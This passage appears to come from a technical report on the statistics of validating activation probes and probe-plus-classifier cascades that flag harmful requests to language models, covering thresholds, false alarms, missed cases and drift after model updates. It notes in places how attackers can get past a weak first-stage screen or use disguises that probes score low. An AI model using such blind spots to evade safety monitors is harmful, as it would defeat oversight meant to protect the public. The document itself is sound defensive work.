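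Gao set thresholds on 100 independent harmless cases, conservatively enough to be 95% confident that the true false-positive rate was below the target. On the test cases, two detectors with a target of at most 10% raised false alarms in 18.7% and 20% of harmless cases. If the test cases had resembled the 100 used to set the thresholds, the chance of a rate of 18.7% or more would have been about 0.2%. Another probe had an AUROC of 0.92 on single attempts, but at the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the malicious instructions. Gao had required at least 40 such cases and so classed the evidence as insufficient, although two more could hardly have made the probe's detection rate acceptable.

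In a second test, on an agent that uses a web browser, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting the threshold. Certifying even a 10% false-positive rate requires 29, so the prespecified rule produced no threshold and the detector never raised an alarm. Gao did not count the resulting false-positive rate of zero as a success.

When a fixed threshold fails, the developer can use the test cases to adjust it. Those cases then become part of the data used to set the threshold, so measuring the new threshold's error rates requires a fresh sample.

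## Using the probe as a first screen

When harm is rare, a threshold low enough to catch most attacks produces far more false alarms than correct flags. Doctors often handle this problem by using two tests in sequence, which is called serial testing in medicine and a cascade in computer science. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* describes how HIV testing starts with a highly sensitive test to pick out everyone who might be infected, then uses a highly specific one to confirm who is. The confirmatory test can be slow and expensive because only people who screen positive take it.

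An AI company can use a probe as the first screen and have a language model check only the texts the probe flags. Most of the probe's false alarms then use some extra computing time instead of leading to a refused answer.

### Combined error rates

A simple cascade catches a harmful text only if the probe escalates it and the second classifier then flags it. It raises a false alarm only if both detectors make the same mistake. So:

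combined sensitivity = Se₁ × Se₂*

combined FPR = FPR₁ × FPR₂*

Se₁ and FPR₁ are the probe's rates on all traffic. The asterisk marks the second classifier's rates on the texts the probe escalated, which may differ from its rates on all traffic.

Suppose a probe has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% on all traffic. If their errors are independent, the classifier's rates are the same on escalated texts, and the cascade has a sensitivity of 85.5% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. In a million texts with 1,000 harmful ones, the cascade flags 855 harmful texts and 500 harmless ones, a precision of 63%. The classifier alone would flag 900 harmful texts and 9,990 harmless ones, a precision of 8%, and would process all million texts instead of about 51,000.

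It is optimistic to assume that the classifier's errors are independent of the probe's. In the next table, the classifier's overall false-positive rate stays at 1%, but more of its false alarms fall on texts that the probe also wrongly flagged.

| Share of escalated harmless texts that the classifier flags | Combined FPR | False alarms per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 0.05% | 500 | 63% |
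| 5% | 0.25% | 2,498 | 25% |
| 20% (complete overlap) | 1% | 9,990 | 8% |

In the last row, the screen saves computing time but removes none of the classifier's false alarms. Overlap among the misses raises sensitivity. If the classifier misses every harmful text that the probe misses, the cascade's sensitivity is 90% instead of 85.5%. No pattern of misses can lower it below 85%. With these rates, correlated errors can multiply the false alarms by 20 but change sensitivity by only a few points.

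*Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a bowel infection in sheep, writes the same relationship with a covariance term:

combined FPR = FPR₁ × FPR₂ + covariance

For two good detectors the product is tiny, so even a small covariance can be much larger than it.

Clinical tests done in sequence can make errors on the same people. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives data on patients who twice took a test for hidden blood in the stool, a possible sign of bowel cancer. Of 1,299 people without cancer, 129 tested positive the first time and 111 the second time. If the errors had been independent, about 11 people would have tested positive twice, but 63 did. Requiring two positives therefore removed about half of the first test's false alarms, rather than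 the nine-tenths expected with independent errors. A likely reason is that some people bleed from harmless causes and test positive both times. A probe and a language model that both react to the word "anthrax" would have the same problem.

Testing each detector separately cannot show how much their errors overlap. According to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, researchers commonly assume that tests are independent, partly because this simplifies the mathematics and partly because manufacturers don't usually report how their tests depend on one another.

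### Validating a cascade

Harm that the screen misses never reaches the second classifier, so in the invented example even a perfect second classifier would raise the cascade's sensitivity only to 95%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that attackers can exploit this with prompts that get past the weak first detector. A company that validates only its second classifier, however thoroughly, has not measured how easily attackers can get past the first.

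The second classifier also receives a harder mix of texts than the traffic as a whole. The error rates that Kramár and colleagues published for Google's probe show how much harder. Suppose that 99% of harmless traffic is ordinary coding and 1% is security questions, and that the selected probe sends every text it flags to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| | All harmless traffic | Harmless texts the probe escalates |
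|---|---|---|
| Share that are security questions | 1% | 8.8% |
| Flash's false-positive rate | 0.44% | 1.5% |

The calculation assumes that the two detectors' errors are independent within each kind of text. Even so, Flash's false-positive rate is about three and a half times as high on the escalated texts, because the probe selects the kind of text on which Flash also makes mistakes. If their errors also overlapped within each kind, the rate would be even higher.

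Sensitivity can also change. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests are positively dependent, the second is more sensitive among people who tested positive on the first and less sensitive among the rest. A classifier's sensitivity on a general set of attacks may therefore understate its sensitivity on the attacks the probe flags.

With a labelled validation set, researchers can measure the combined rates directly, without assuming independence. They can run both detectors on every case, including those that the probe would not have escalated, and count each combination of results separately for harmful and harmless cases. Fanshawe and colleagues recommend tabulating the results this way.

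### Anthropic's weighted cascade

In the system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the second-stage classifier is a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5. For exchanges that the probe escalates, the system decides on a weighted sum of the two scores, taken before the sigmoid:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe's score still affects the decision after the probe escalates an exchange, because the final score is a weighted sum of the probe's and the classifier's scores. If the system refused at a final score of 0 and the probe's score was −2, the classifier's score would have to exceed 2.4 to cause a refusal. The error rates of the classifier alone therefore don't describe the second stage, so the test to validate at that stage is the weighted sum.

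In the shadow deployment, the probe escalated 55,000 of every million queries (5.5%) and 500 ended in refusal (0.05%), so fewer than 1% of escalated exchanges were refused. A sensitive screen should produce a large drop like this, but these rates don't show how many of the escalated or refused exchanges were harmful.

The saving in compute is easier to verify. Anthropic's previous cascade screened with a small language model, which used about a third as much compute as the second classifier and escalated about 10% of traffic. Each exchange therefore took on average 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of one run of the second classifier, and the screen accounted for 77% of that. A probe uses almost no compute, so the average falls to about 0.055, from running the second classifier on the 5.5% of traffic that the probe escalates. The ratio of 0.43 to 0.055 is about 8, which matches the reduction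 Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report.

They also argue that a probe complements a classifier better than a second classifier does. On their test set, the rank correlation between the probe's scores and the Haiku-based classifier's scores was lower than the correlation between two language-model classifiers. This is limited evidence that the probe and the classifier make independent errors. Two accurate detectors will agree because both detect harm, so a lower correlation may also mean that one of them is less accurate. And the test set contained only exchanges from attempted attacks, while the benefit of a cascade depends mostly on whether the detectors raise false alarms on the same harmless texts. The paper reports that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did, but not how much the false alarms overlapped.

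A more convincing result is that averaging the probe with the Haiku-based classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone, while combining the two language-model classifiers helped much less. At its threshold, each system refused 0.1% of the same public chats, so the combination's advantage did not come from refusing more of them.

The earlier study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues offers some evidence about false alarms. Their cascade treated everything scoring below the first threshold as harmless and left the rest to the strongest classifier, rather than averaging scores. At some settings it slightly outperformed that classifier running on everything, so the screen must have removed many of the strong classifier's false alarms while losing few of its correct detections. The researchers cut costs more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. However, they used attacks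 aimed at other systems, and they caution that the advantage may disappear if attackers learn to get past the screen.

### Google's two thresholds

Kramár and colleagues give the probe more authority. Below a lower threshold their cascade accepts the prompt, above an upper threshold it flags the prompt without a second opinion, and only in between does a language model decide. Medicine has a similar rule, called "believe the extreme", in which only patients with an indeterminate first result take the second test. The sensitivity is now a sum:

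combined sensitivity = (share of harmful texts above the upper threshold) + (share in between) × Se₂*

The false-positive rate is calculated the same way, using harmless texts instead of harmful ones. If 0.1% of harmless texts score above the upper threshold, 8% fall between the two thresholds, and the language model flags 2% of that 8%, the combined rate is 0.1% + 0.16% = 0.26%. Improving the language model cannot bring the combined rate below 0.1%.

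The upper threshold saves the cost of checking obvious attacks. The saving matters on a test set full of attacks, but it is small in live traffic, where very few prompts score that high. Checking those prompts would also give a second opinion on any harmless ones that look like attacks. A company that refuses flagged prompts therefore has little reason to skip the check.

In the study's main result, sending 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. An appendix gives the share as about 3% for the same setting. Sending more cases raised the error, which suggests the probe was right about some prompts that Flash misjudged.

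The error bars are wide, and most of them overlap, so Kramár and colleagues advise caution about the ranking. The bars themselves are also rough. To calculate them, the researchers approximated the cascade's error as an average of the two detectors' overall errors, weighted by the share of cases each one decides. With 8% going to Flash, that gives:

0.92 × 2.64% + 0.08 × 2.04% = 2.59%

This is worse than Flash alone, so the approximation contradicts the result whose uncertainty it is meant to describe. The approximation treats the 8% as average cases, but the cascade benefits from selecting the cases where the probe is unsure. The cascade's advantage over Flash is plausible but unproven.

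### Probes and language models at the same cost

McKenzie and colleagues asked which monitor performs best for a given amount of computation. They trained probes on about 8,000 synthetic examples from GPT-4o. They compared these probes with Llama and Gemma models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, some fine-tuned on the same examples and others given only instructions. The six test datasets included medical notes, conversations with chatbots and posts about mental health.

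The probes did about as well as the medium-sized language models with roughly a millionth of the compute. The largest models did better, especially where false alarms must be rare. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best one caught 55% of high-stakes conversations, while the probe caught 43%. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, which may have favoured the probes and the fine-tuned models, since they were trained on its labels.

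To combine the probe with a language model, the researchers ranked all conversations by probe score and sent those closest to the median to the language model. They averaged the two scores for these conversations and kept the probe's score for the others. Sending a fine-tuned Llama with eight billion parameters only the 40% of conversations nearest the median worked as well as having it read all of them. The combination often matched a language model while using a half to a third of the compute. Even some language models that performed worse than the probe improved its results, which suggests that they made different mistakes. However, adding the probe did not improve on the best performance of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and averaging the probe's scores with those of the smallest Gemma, when it was given instructions but not fine-tuned, made the results much worse than the probe's alone.

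The routing rule works on the test set because half of the conversations are high-stakes, so the median score falls where the two groups meet. In live traffic, the median would fall among ordinary harmless texts. If the invented probe scored a million texts, 1,000 of them harmful, at least 950 of the harmful texts would be among the 51,000 highest scores. A language model that read the 100,000 texts nearest the median would therefore find almost none of the harmful ones. McKenzie and colleagues advise against using this rule in deployment, though their experiment supports the general idea that probes and language models complement each other.

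### Results for the system and results for its parts

The three studies measured different things about their complete systems, and some of their most informative figures apply only to a component.

| | Cunningham, Wei and colleagues | Kramár and colleagues | McKenzie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the probe escalates | Scores above a threshold | Scores between two thresholds | Scores nearest the median |
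| Who decides on escalated cases | Weighted sum of both scores | Language model alone | Average of both scores |
| Measured for the whole system | Refusals on live traffic, computing cost, resistance to human attackers | Weighted error on test sets, computing cost | Average AUROC on balanced test sets, computing cost |
| Measured only for components | Attacks that get past the probe at a strict threshold; correlation of scores | Error rates for each of nine kinds of prompt | Sensitivity at a 1% false-positive rate |

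Of the three studies, only Anthropic's has results for a complete cascade on live traffic and against people trying to defeat it. The cascade can catch only the harmful chats that its probe escalates, but the study doesn't report the probe's sensitivity at the loose threshold used for escalation. It reports results for the probe alone only at a threshold that refuses 0.1% of chats. Google's nine error rates can't be combined into rates for the cascade because they don't show which prompts both detectors got wrong. The high-stakes study reports an AUROC averaged over balanced test sets, which is little help in judging whether its combined monitor would work at a false-positive rate that users could tolerate.

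### What happens after a flag

Each stage of a cascade needs its own threshold because a flag has different consequences at each stage. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a probe could operate at a false-positive rate of 20% to 40% if its flags only lead to further analysis. That rate is tolerable for users, but the language model would still read at least a fifth of the traffic. The probe would therefore reduce the model's reading at most fivefold, compared with eighteenfold at a false-positive rate of 5.5%.

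Logging a flag without acting on it has no immediate effect on the user, so a company can use a loose threshold. This becomes a problem if the company later counts the flags against an account, because a customer who uses the service heavily will accumulate false ones.

Human review needs a much stricter filter. Anthropic's probe escalates 55,000 of every million exchanges, which would take more than 900 hours to read at one minute each. The whole system flags 500, which would take about eight hours. Having an employee read a private conversation also intrudes on the user, even when the reviewer finds nothing wrong.

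Of the possible responses to a flag, refusal disrupts the user most. In a system that scores an answer as the model writes it, a single flag blocks the rest of the answer. A probe that wrongly flags 5% of harmless exchanges is a reasonable first screen, but if every flag led to a refusal, the system would refuse one in twenty harmless requests.

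## Finding missed cases and sizing the sample

Reviewers usually check the conversations a detector flags but not most of those it passes, so the company rarely learns how much harm the detector missed. Medicine has the same problem, called partial verification, when only some patients get the reference standard, typically those who test positive. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only for men whose PSA is above a limit, so little is known about how many men below it have cancer.

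Reviewing the flags is enough to measure precision, but sensitivity also depends on the harmful cases the detector missed. Pavlou and colleagues warn that verifying only positive results makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. If a company reviews only the flags, it will calculate a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0% from the reviewed cases, however good the detector is.

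### What an empty sample shows

Suppose a detector flags 500 of one million exchanges and reviewers confirm that 200 of the 500 are harmful, so its precision is 40%. The reviewers then read 3,000 randomly chosen exchanges from the 999,500 that the detector did not flag, and find nothing harmful.

If a share p of the unflagged exchanges is harmful, the chance that a random sample of n contains none is:

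(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. Statisticians therefore use the "rule of three", which puts the 95% upper limit for the true share at 3/n after n cases with no events. Here the limit is 3/3,000 = 0.1%, or about 1,000 missed exchanges, so sensitivity could be anywhere from 200/(200 + 1,000) = 17% to 100%.

*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact version for a finite set of records. It is slightly stricter because it allows a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end instead of 5%. Under this version, the example could have up to about 1,230 missed exchanges and a sensitivity as low as 14%.

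To show that sensitivity is at least 80%, the company would have to show that the detector missed no more than 50 harmful exchanges. Reviewers would have to read about 60,000 unflagged exchanges and find nothing harmful, which would take 1,000 hours at a minute each. Even if the detector had missed only 25, there would be only about a one-in-five chance that a sample of that size contained none of them. The labels also have to be very accurate. A reviewer who wrongly labels one in 1,000 harmless exchanges as harmful would report about three missed cases in a sample of 3,000 that had none.

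### The Begg–Greenes correction

Begg and Greenes published the standard correction for partial verification in 1983. Let N₊ and N₋ be the numbers of flagged and unflagged cases, and p₊ and p₋ the share of each group that is harmful. The detector catches N₊p₊ harmful cases and misses N₋p₋, so:

sensitivity = N₊p₊ / (N₊p₊ + N₋p₋)

The company knows N₊ and N₋ from its logs. The correction estimates p₊ and p₋ from the reviewed cases in each group, then applies each estimate to its whole group.

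In Cronin and Vickers's hypothetical example, 100 of 500 patients have an abnormal scan. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. The biopsied patients alone give a sensitivity of 50/55, or 91%. Applying the biopsy rates of cancer to all 500 patients gives about 67 cancers among those with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal ones, so the corrected sensitivity is 57%. Specificity rises from 58% to 91%.

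The correction assumes that only the test result influenced which exchanges were verified. Random sampling within each group guarantees this. The assumption fails if reviewers read unflagged exchanges because a user complained or an account already looked suspicious. Those exchanges probably contain more harm than the rest, so extrapolating from them would make sensitivity look too low.

Even when the assumption holds, the result can depend on a few cases. If only one of the 40 patients had cancer, rather than five, the corrected sensitivity would be 87%, and with none it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which 10% were verified and the true AUROC was 0.75. The corrected AUROC was close to the true value on average, but the middle 95% of estimates ran from 0.58 to 0.86. They compare that precision to that of a fully verified study of only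 100 patients.

### Sampling by probe score

Reviewers can use the probe's scores to concentrate on the unflagged exchanges that came closest to the threshold. In this version of the example, they divide the same 3,000 reviews equally among three ranges of scores:

| Probe score | Exchanges | Reviewed | Found harmful | Estimated harmful in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 500 | 500 | 200 | 200 |
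| Just below it | 4,500 | 1,000 | 20 | 90 |
| Middling | 95,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 95 |
| Low | 900,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Each estimate is the number of exchanges multiplied by the share of reviewed exchanges that were harmful. This is the same weighting as in the nested case-control design. Sensitivity is 200/385, or 52%.

This is consistent with the random sample containing no missed exchanges. If 185 of the 999,500 exchanges were missed, a random sample of 3,000 would contain none of them 57% of the time. Sampling by score found 21 for the same effort, and the developer can read those to see what the probe overlooks.

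The sensitivity estimate is still uncertain. The one harmful exchange found in the middling range represents 95 exchanges, so finding none there would have raised sensitivity to 69%, and finding two would have lowered it to 42%. The low range adds more uncertainty. By the rule of three, finding no harmful exchanges in 1,000 reviews is compatible with a rate as high as 0.3%, which would mean 2,700 harmful exchanges in that range and a sensitivity of about 6%. This lower limit is below what simple random sampling would give, because only a third of the reviews went to the range that contains 90% of the traffic.

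### Harm that gets a very low score

Sampling by score works best when missed cases lie near the threshold. Suppose instead that another 600 harmful exchanges use a disguise the probe doesn't detect, and all score low. The true sensitivity is then 200/985, or 20%. A random 1,000 from the low range would contain none of the 600 about half the time, and the company would still report 52%. If the sample happened to contain one, the estimate would drop to 16%. The correction is roughly right on average over many samples, but the company draws only one. If it assumes low-scoring exchanges are safe and reviews none, it will never discover the error.

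Wang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *A chart review process aided by natural language processing*, tested whether diagnosis codes in insurance claims identify intentional self-harm among 62,129 patients with obesity. They counted 47,308 patients as negative without review because neither the claims nor the clinical notes mentioned anything related to self-harm. State death records listed 26 suicides, 23 of which the codes had missed and the notes gave no sign of. Chart review found only one more missed case. Without the death records, the researchers would have counted the 23 as correct negatives.

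Few kinds of AI misuse leave evidence as reliable as a death record, though reports from victims or other companies may occasionally serve the same purpose. A more practical step is to select part of the sample using information other than the probe's score, such as a language model's classification or the account's history, because misuse disguised well enough to evade the probe may still be detectable that way. The company still needs a random sample of the rest.

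### Adaptive sampling for rare outcomes

Reviewers can also decide how much to read as they go. Wang, Hahn and colleagues reviewed charts in batches of ten, half with a self-harm code and half without. Their rule was to stop once the 95% interval for precision lay entirely above or entirely below 75%. They read the remaining charts anyway to see what they would have missed by stopping early.

| | At the stopping point (120 charts) | After all 530 charts |
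|---|---|---|
| Precision | 60% (47–72%) | 63% (58–69%) |
| Sensitivity | 93% (21–94%) | 82% (49–92%) |

The rule would have saved 77% of the reviewing with little loss for precision, but it was much less useful for sensitivity. The published counts imply that the later fall in sensitivity to 82% came from a single chart, the only missed case among 265 reviewed charts. Those charts represented 14,260 patients, so that one chart counted as about 54 missed cases. A company that stops reviewing once it knows its detector's precision may know almost nothing about its sensitivity.

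More elaborate schemes move reviews to the groups where they reduce uncertainty most. Neyman allocation gives each group h a number of reviews in proportion to:

Nₕ × √(pₕ(1 − pₕ))

Here Nₕ is the group's size and pₕ is its share of harmful cases, estimated from earlier reviews. Hahn, Schneeweiss and Wang (2025), in *Adaptive multi-wave sampling for efficient chart validation*, compared adaptive allocation with simpler methods in simulated reviews that aimed to measure precision, and found that simple random sampling often did about as well. In simulations by Tang and colleagues, where sensitivity mattered most, adaptive allocation helped when missed cases were concentrated in certain risk groups but made little difference when the risk score was a weak predictor.

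This method can fail when outcomes are rare. In the example above, the estimated share for the low range is zero, so the formula would give it none of the next 3,000 reviews. Hahn and colleagues suggest a minimum number of reviews for every group, because a group that gets none may never be sampled again. Tang and colleagues instead add half a case to the count and one to the number of reviews, which turns 0/1,000 into 0.5/1,001. The half case is arbitrary, but it allocates about 2,470 of the next 3,000 reviews to the low range, where most of the uncertainty is.

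Tang and colleagues also show how to plan the number of reviews in advance by adding up the algorithm's predicted probabilities for the cases it did not flag. This is risky for a probe because its scores are rarely calibrated, and if it fails to detect a kind of harm, its scores will also imply that it missed almost no cases of that kind.

### How many harmless cases a low false-positive rate needs

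False-positive rates are easier to measure because harmless cases are plentiful, but measuring very low rates still requires large samples. The usual approximate confidence interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate)/n). With no false alarms, this interval has zero width, which wrongly implies certainty. Zhong and colleagues similarly warn about such approximations when some cells of the table are nearly empty. An exact interval, calculated from the binomial distribution, avoids the problem. When there are no false alarms, the rule of three gives a value close to the exact one-sided 95% limit.

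The table lists how many independent harmless cases a developer needs to test to show, with 95% confidence, that a probe's false-positive rate is below a given limit. The last column gives the chance of success if the probe's true rate is half that limit.

| False alarms allowed | Cases needed for 0.1% | Cases needed for 0.05% | Chance that the probe passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 22% |
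| 2 | 6,300 | 12,600 | 39% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 21,000 | 57% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 33,900 | 77% |

The smallest test takes little work, but a good probe will usually fail it. The developer has to choose the row before testing, because adding cases until the result looks acceptable makes a false pass more likely. By the same arithmetic, Gao needed 29 harmless cases to certify a 10% rate, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%.

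Published tests often fall short of these numbers. The attention probe that Kramár and colleagues tested raised no false alarms on 812 harmless, very long prompts, but with so few prompts the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.37%. Their set of 33,132 ordinary coding prompts is large enough to test a limit of 0.05%.

Llorente-Saguer reported sensitivity at a 1% false-positive rate using 500 harmless prompts from Alpaca and 250 from XSTest. One per cent of 750 is 7.5, so the seven or eight highest-scoring harmless prompts determine the threshold. A threshold set this way could plausibly have an actual false-positive rate from 0.5% to 1.9% on new prompts from the same sources.

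This explains why some of the study's sensitivity figures are so uncertain. For example, the 72% sensitivity for Qwen2.5 without refusals has an interval from 46% to 84%. The test's 670 harmful prompts would by themselves give an interval of only about 68% to 75%. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the position of the threshold, so adding harmless prompts would narrow the interval far more than adding harmful ones.

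### Clustering by user or template

All these calculations assume independent cases. Exchanges from the same user tend to resemble each other, and so do prompts made from the same template. If a probe wrongly flags one question from a virologist, it will probably flag others. With m cases in each cluster and a correlation ρ between the results within a cluster, the effective sample size is approximately:

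n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Suppose a developer tests 6,000 harmless exchanges, 20 from each of 300 users, and ρ is 0.2. The divisor is 4.8, so the exchanges carry about as much information as 1,250 independent ones. If the probe flags none of them, the developer can claim a false-positive rate below 0.24%, rather than the 0.05% that 6,000 independent exchanges would support.

The 17,108 known jailbreaks in Kramár and colleagues' set are disguised versions of the short attacks in the test set. The dataset table lists 918 short attacks, so there are about 19 versions of each. The selected probe missed 2.4% of the jailbreaks. If the prompts were independent, the 95% interval would be 2.2% to 2.6%. With an assumed correlation (ρ) of 0.3 among versions of the same attack, it would be 1.8% to 3.0%.

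The prompts also cluster by disguise, which matters more for predicting how the probe would handle a new disguise. Even thousands of prompts provide little evidence about this if they all use the same few dozen disguises.

The simplest solution is to sample one exchange per user or one prompt per template. Heavy users then count for less than their share of the traffic, so the developer may need to weight the results. Another option is the bootstrap, which recalculates the result on many random resamples of the data. The developer has to resample whole users or templates, not single prompts. If the original sample has no false alarms, every resample will also have none, and the bootstrap will wrongly show no uncertainty in the false alarm rate.

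### Variation between training runs

Training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed, so two runs on the same data with different seeds can produce different probes. Kramár and colleagues trained each design with 100 seeds and kept the probe with the lowest weighted error on the validation data.

This procedure is fair because the test data played no part in choosing the seed. For the design the researchers selected, the weighted test error was 2.7% for the median seed, 2.6% for the chosen seed and 2.2% for the best seed. Another design was far less stable, with errors of 7.6%, 4.5% and 2.2% respectively. The published figures describe a seed chosen from 100 attempts, so a team that trains a probe once should expect an error closer to the median.

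Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe's design matters more than its random seed. The gap between the best design and the mean-pooled linear probe was over 13 times the median gain from choosing a seed, but only about five times the average gain, because a few unstable designs benefited a lot. In their tests on public datasets on subjects such as ethics and news, the best of 100 seeds had an AUROC that was on average 0.011 higher than the median seed's.

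The study's error bars measure different kinds of uncertainty. Those for the probes show how much the result would vary with another 100 seeds, but leave out the uncertainty from the limited number of test prompts. Those for Gemini 2.5 Flash show only the uncertainty from the test prompts. The significance tests between probes also vary only the seeds. The selected design beat the attention probe in more than 99.6% of simulated repetitions, but beat a probe found by automated search in only 51%. The first result is good evidence that the selected design would still beat the attention probe after retraining, but weaker evidence that it would do so on other prompts.

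### Comparing two detectors on the same cases

A comparison is more precise when both detectors classify the same cases, because only the cases on which they disagree affect the difference. Suppose two detectors score 1,000 harmful prompts:

| | B flags | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 780 | 20 | 800 |
| A misses | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Total | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |

B's sensitivity is three percentage points higher. If the developer treated the results as coming from two separate samples, the 95% interval for the difference would run from −0.4 to 6.4 points, and B might be no better. The paired calculation uses the 20 and the 50:

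standard error = √[20 + 50 − (50 − 20)²/1,000] / 1,000 = 0.83 percentage points

The interval is now 1.4 to 4.6 points. By McNemar's test, if the detectors were equally sensitive, 70 disagreements would split at least as unevenly as 20 to 50 about 1 time in 2,300. Readers can't calculate this from each detector's overall error rates alone, so researchers should also publish the table of disagreements.

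Pairing also helps with partial verification, when reviewers check only the flagged exchanges. Suppose detectors A and B run on the same million exchanges, and reviewers confirm 200 of A's flags and 260 of B's. Each detector's sensitivity is its confirmed count divided by the total number of harmful exchanges. That total is unknown, but it is the same for both detectors, so it cancels when one sensitivity is divided by the other. B is therefore 1.3 times as sensitive as A on this traffic, however many harmful exchanges both missed. A company can use this ratio to choose between detectors without reading any unflagged traffic.

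Reviewers must also sample exchanges that neither detector flagged if they want to estimate either detector's absolute sensitivity. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the Begg–Greenes correction to three screening tests, using the verified cases to estimate how many unverified people have the condition. Three detectors have eight possible combinations of results. On live traffic, nearly all exchanges would fall into the combination where no detector raised a flag, and a few missed cases there would again determine the estimate.

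## Revalidating after the model, the traffic or the attackers change

Even a careful estimate of a probe's accuracy applies only to one model's activations, the traffic of one period, and the attacks in use at the time. A change in any of these can make the estimate wrong, and each kind of change needs a different check.

### A new version of the model

Companies train their models further, compress them to cut running costs and replace them with newer ones. These changes usually shift the activations, but the probe's weights stay the same.

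Llorente-Saguer tested this on four families of small models by taking the harm direction from each family's base model, which was trained only to predict text, and applying it to the version trained to follow instructions. The table compares this direction's sensitivity at a 1% false-positive rate with that of a direction fitted to the instruction-trained model itself.

| Family | Angle between the two directions | Model's own direction | Direction from the base model |
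|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 18° | 64.3% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | 17° | 82.1% | 81.5% |
| Llama-3.2 | 39° | 82.7% | 75.4% |
| Gemma-3 | 73° | 75.1% | 17.5% |

In three families the old direction lost at most about seven percentage points of sensitivity. In Gemma-3 it lost most of its sensitivity, but a new direction worked well, so the model still distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones. Even the good results are somewhat optimistic, because Llorente-Saguer found the 1% threshold separately for each combination. A company that kept its old threshold as well as its old direction might do worse.

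The angle by which an update rotates the direction between the two classes is a poor warning sign that an old probe has degraded. Tsatsos shows that if the classes were round clouds of equal size and the update only rotated the line between their centres by θ, an old probe would keep a fraction cos θ of their separation. For Gemma-3 that fraction is 29%, which would lower the AUROC from 0.98 to about 0.72, but the measured value was 0.92. In Tsatsos's own tests, on two successors of each of four base models, the direction rotated by 17° to 35°, and the old probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, with no clear relation to the angle.

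### Why a frozen threshold can fail

An update can preserve the ranking of prompts but make the old threshold unsuitable. Suppose harmless prompts average a score of 0 and harmful ones average 3, each group has a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 2.33. An update then raises or lowers every score by 1.

| | FPR | Sensitivity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
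| Every score 1 higher | 9.2% | 95% | 0.98 |
| Every score 1 lower | 0.04% | 37% | 0.98 |

Real updates can do almost exactly this. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes on one version of a model, set a 1% threshold and applied both unchanged to the next version. They ran 18 tests on 16 public updates. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one, while AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. These are four of the tests:

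| Update | Change in FPR | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to instruction-trained | From 1.01% to 15.12% | 39.6% | 79.1% |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base models | About threefold | 42.0% | 57.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | Down by about 95% | 73.8% | 36.5% |
| Tulu 3, last training step | Down by about 10% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

Eight of the ten large increases came from tests in which the researchers gave every model raw text, without the formatting that chat models normally receive. In the other two, the formatting changed along with the weights. The results therefore show only that AUROC would not reveal such an increase, not how often a company should expect one.

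The type of training also seems to matter. When Shire and Kim briefly fine-tuned one Mistral model on general instructions, the false-positive rate at the worst layer reached 1.6 times its target. The same amount of training on safety data raised it to 21 times the target. This comparison rests on one training run of each kind, but it suggests that the check is especially important after a safety update.

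### Checking and repairing a probe after an update

The simplest check is to keep the harmless prompts that set the threshold and score them again with the new model. Because the prompts are the same, any change in their scores must come from the model or the software. Shire and Kim also tried estimating the new rate from the average μ and standard deviation σ of those scores, with Φ for the cumulative normal distribution and T for the threshold:

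estimated FPR = 1 − Φ((T − μ) / σ)

In tests on many layers of the models, the estimate detected 92% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 90% of the rest. Counting the stored prompts above the threshold did about as well, detecting 94% and correctly clearing 89%. A rule based on large drops in AUROC detected 2% of the cases.

If the false-positive rate has moved, the company can set a new threshold on the same prompts. In the nine tests where Shire and Kim tried this, the average false-positive rate returned to within a few per cent of its target. Sensitivity doesn't necessarily recover, and the company can check it only with labelled harmful prompts. For the Mistral update in the first row of the table, sensitivity ended at 35.1%, below the original 39.6%. Gemma-3 is a more extreme case. After re-setting the threshold, a company would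 see a false-positive rate exactly on its 1% target, even though the probe had lost three-quarters of its sensitivity.

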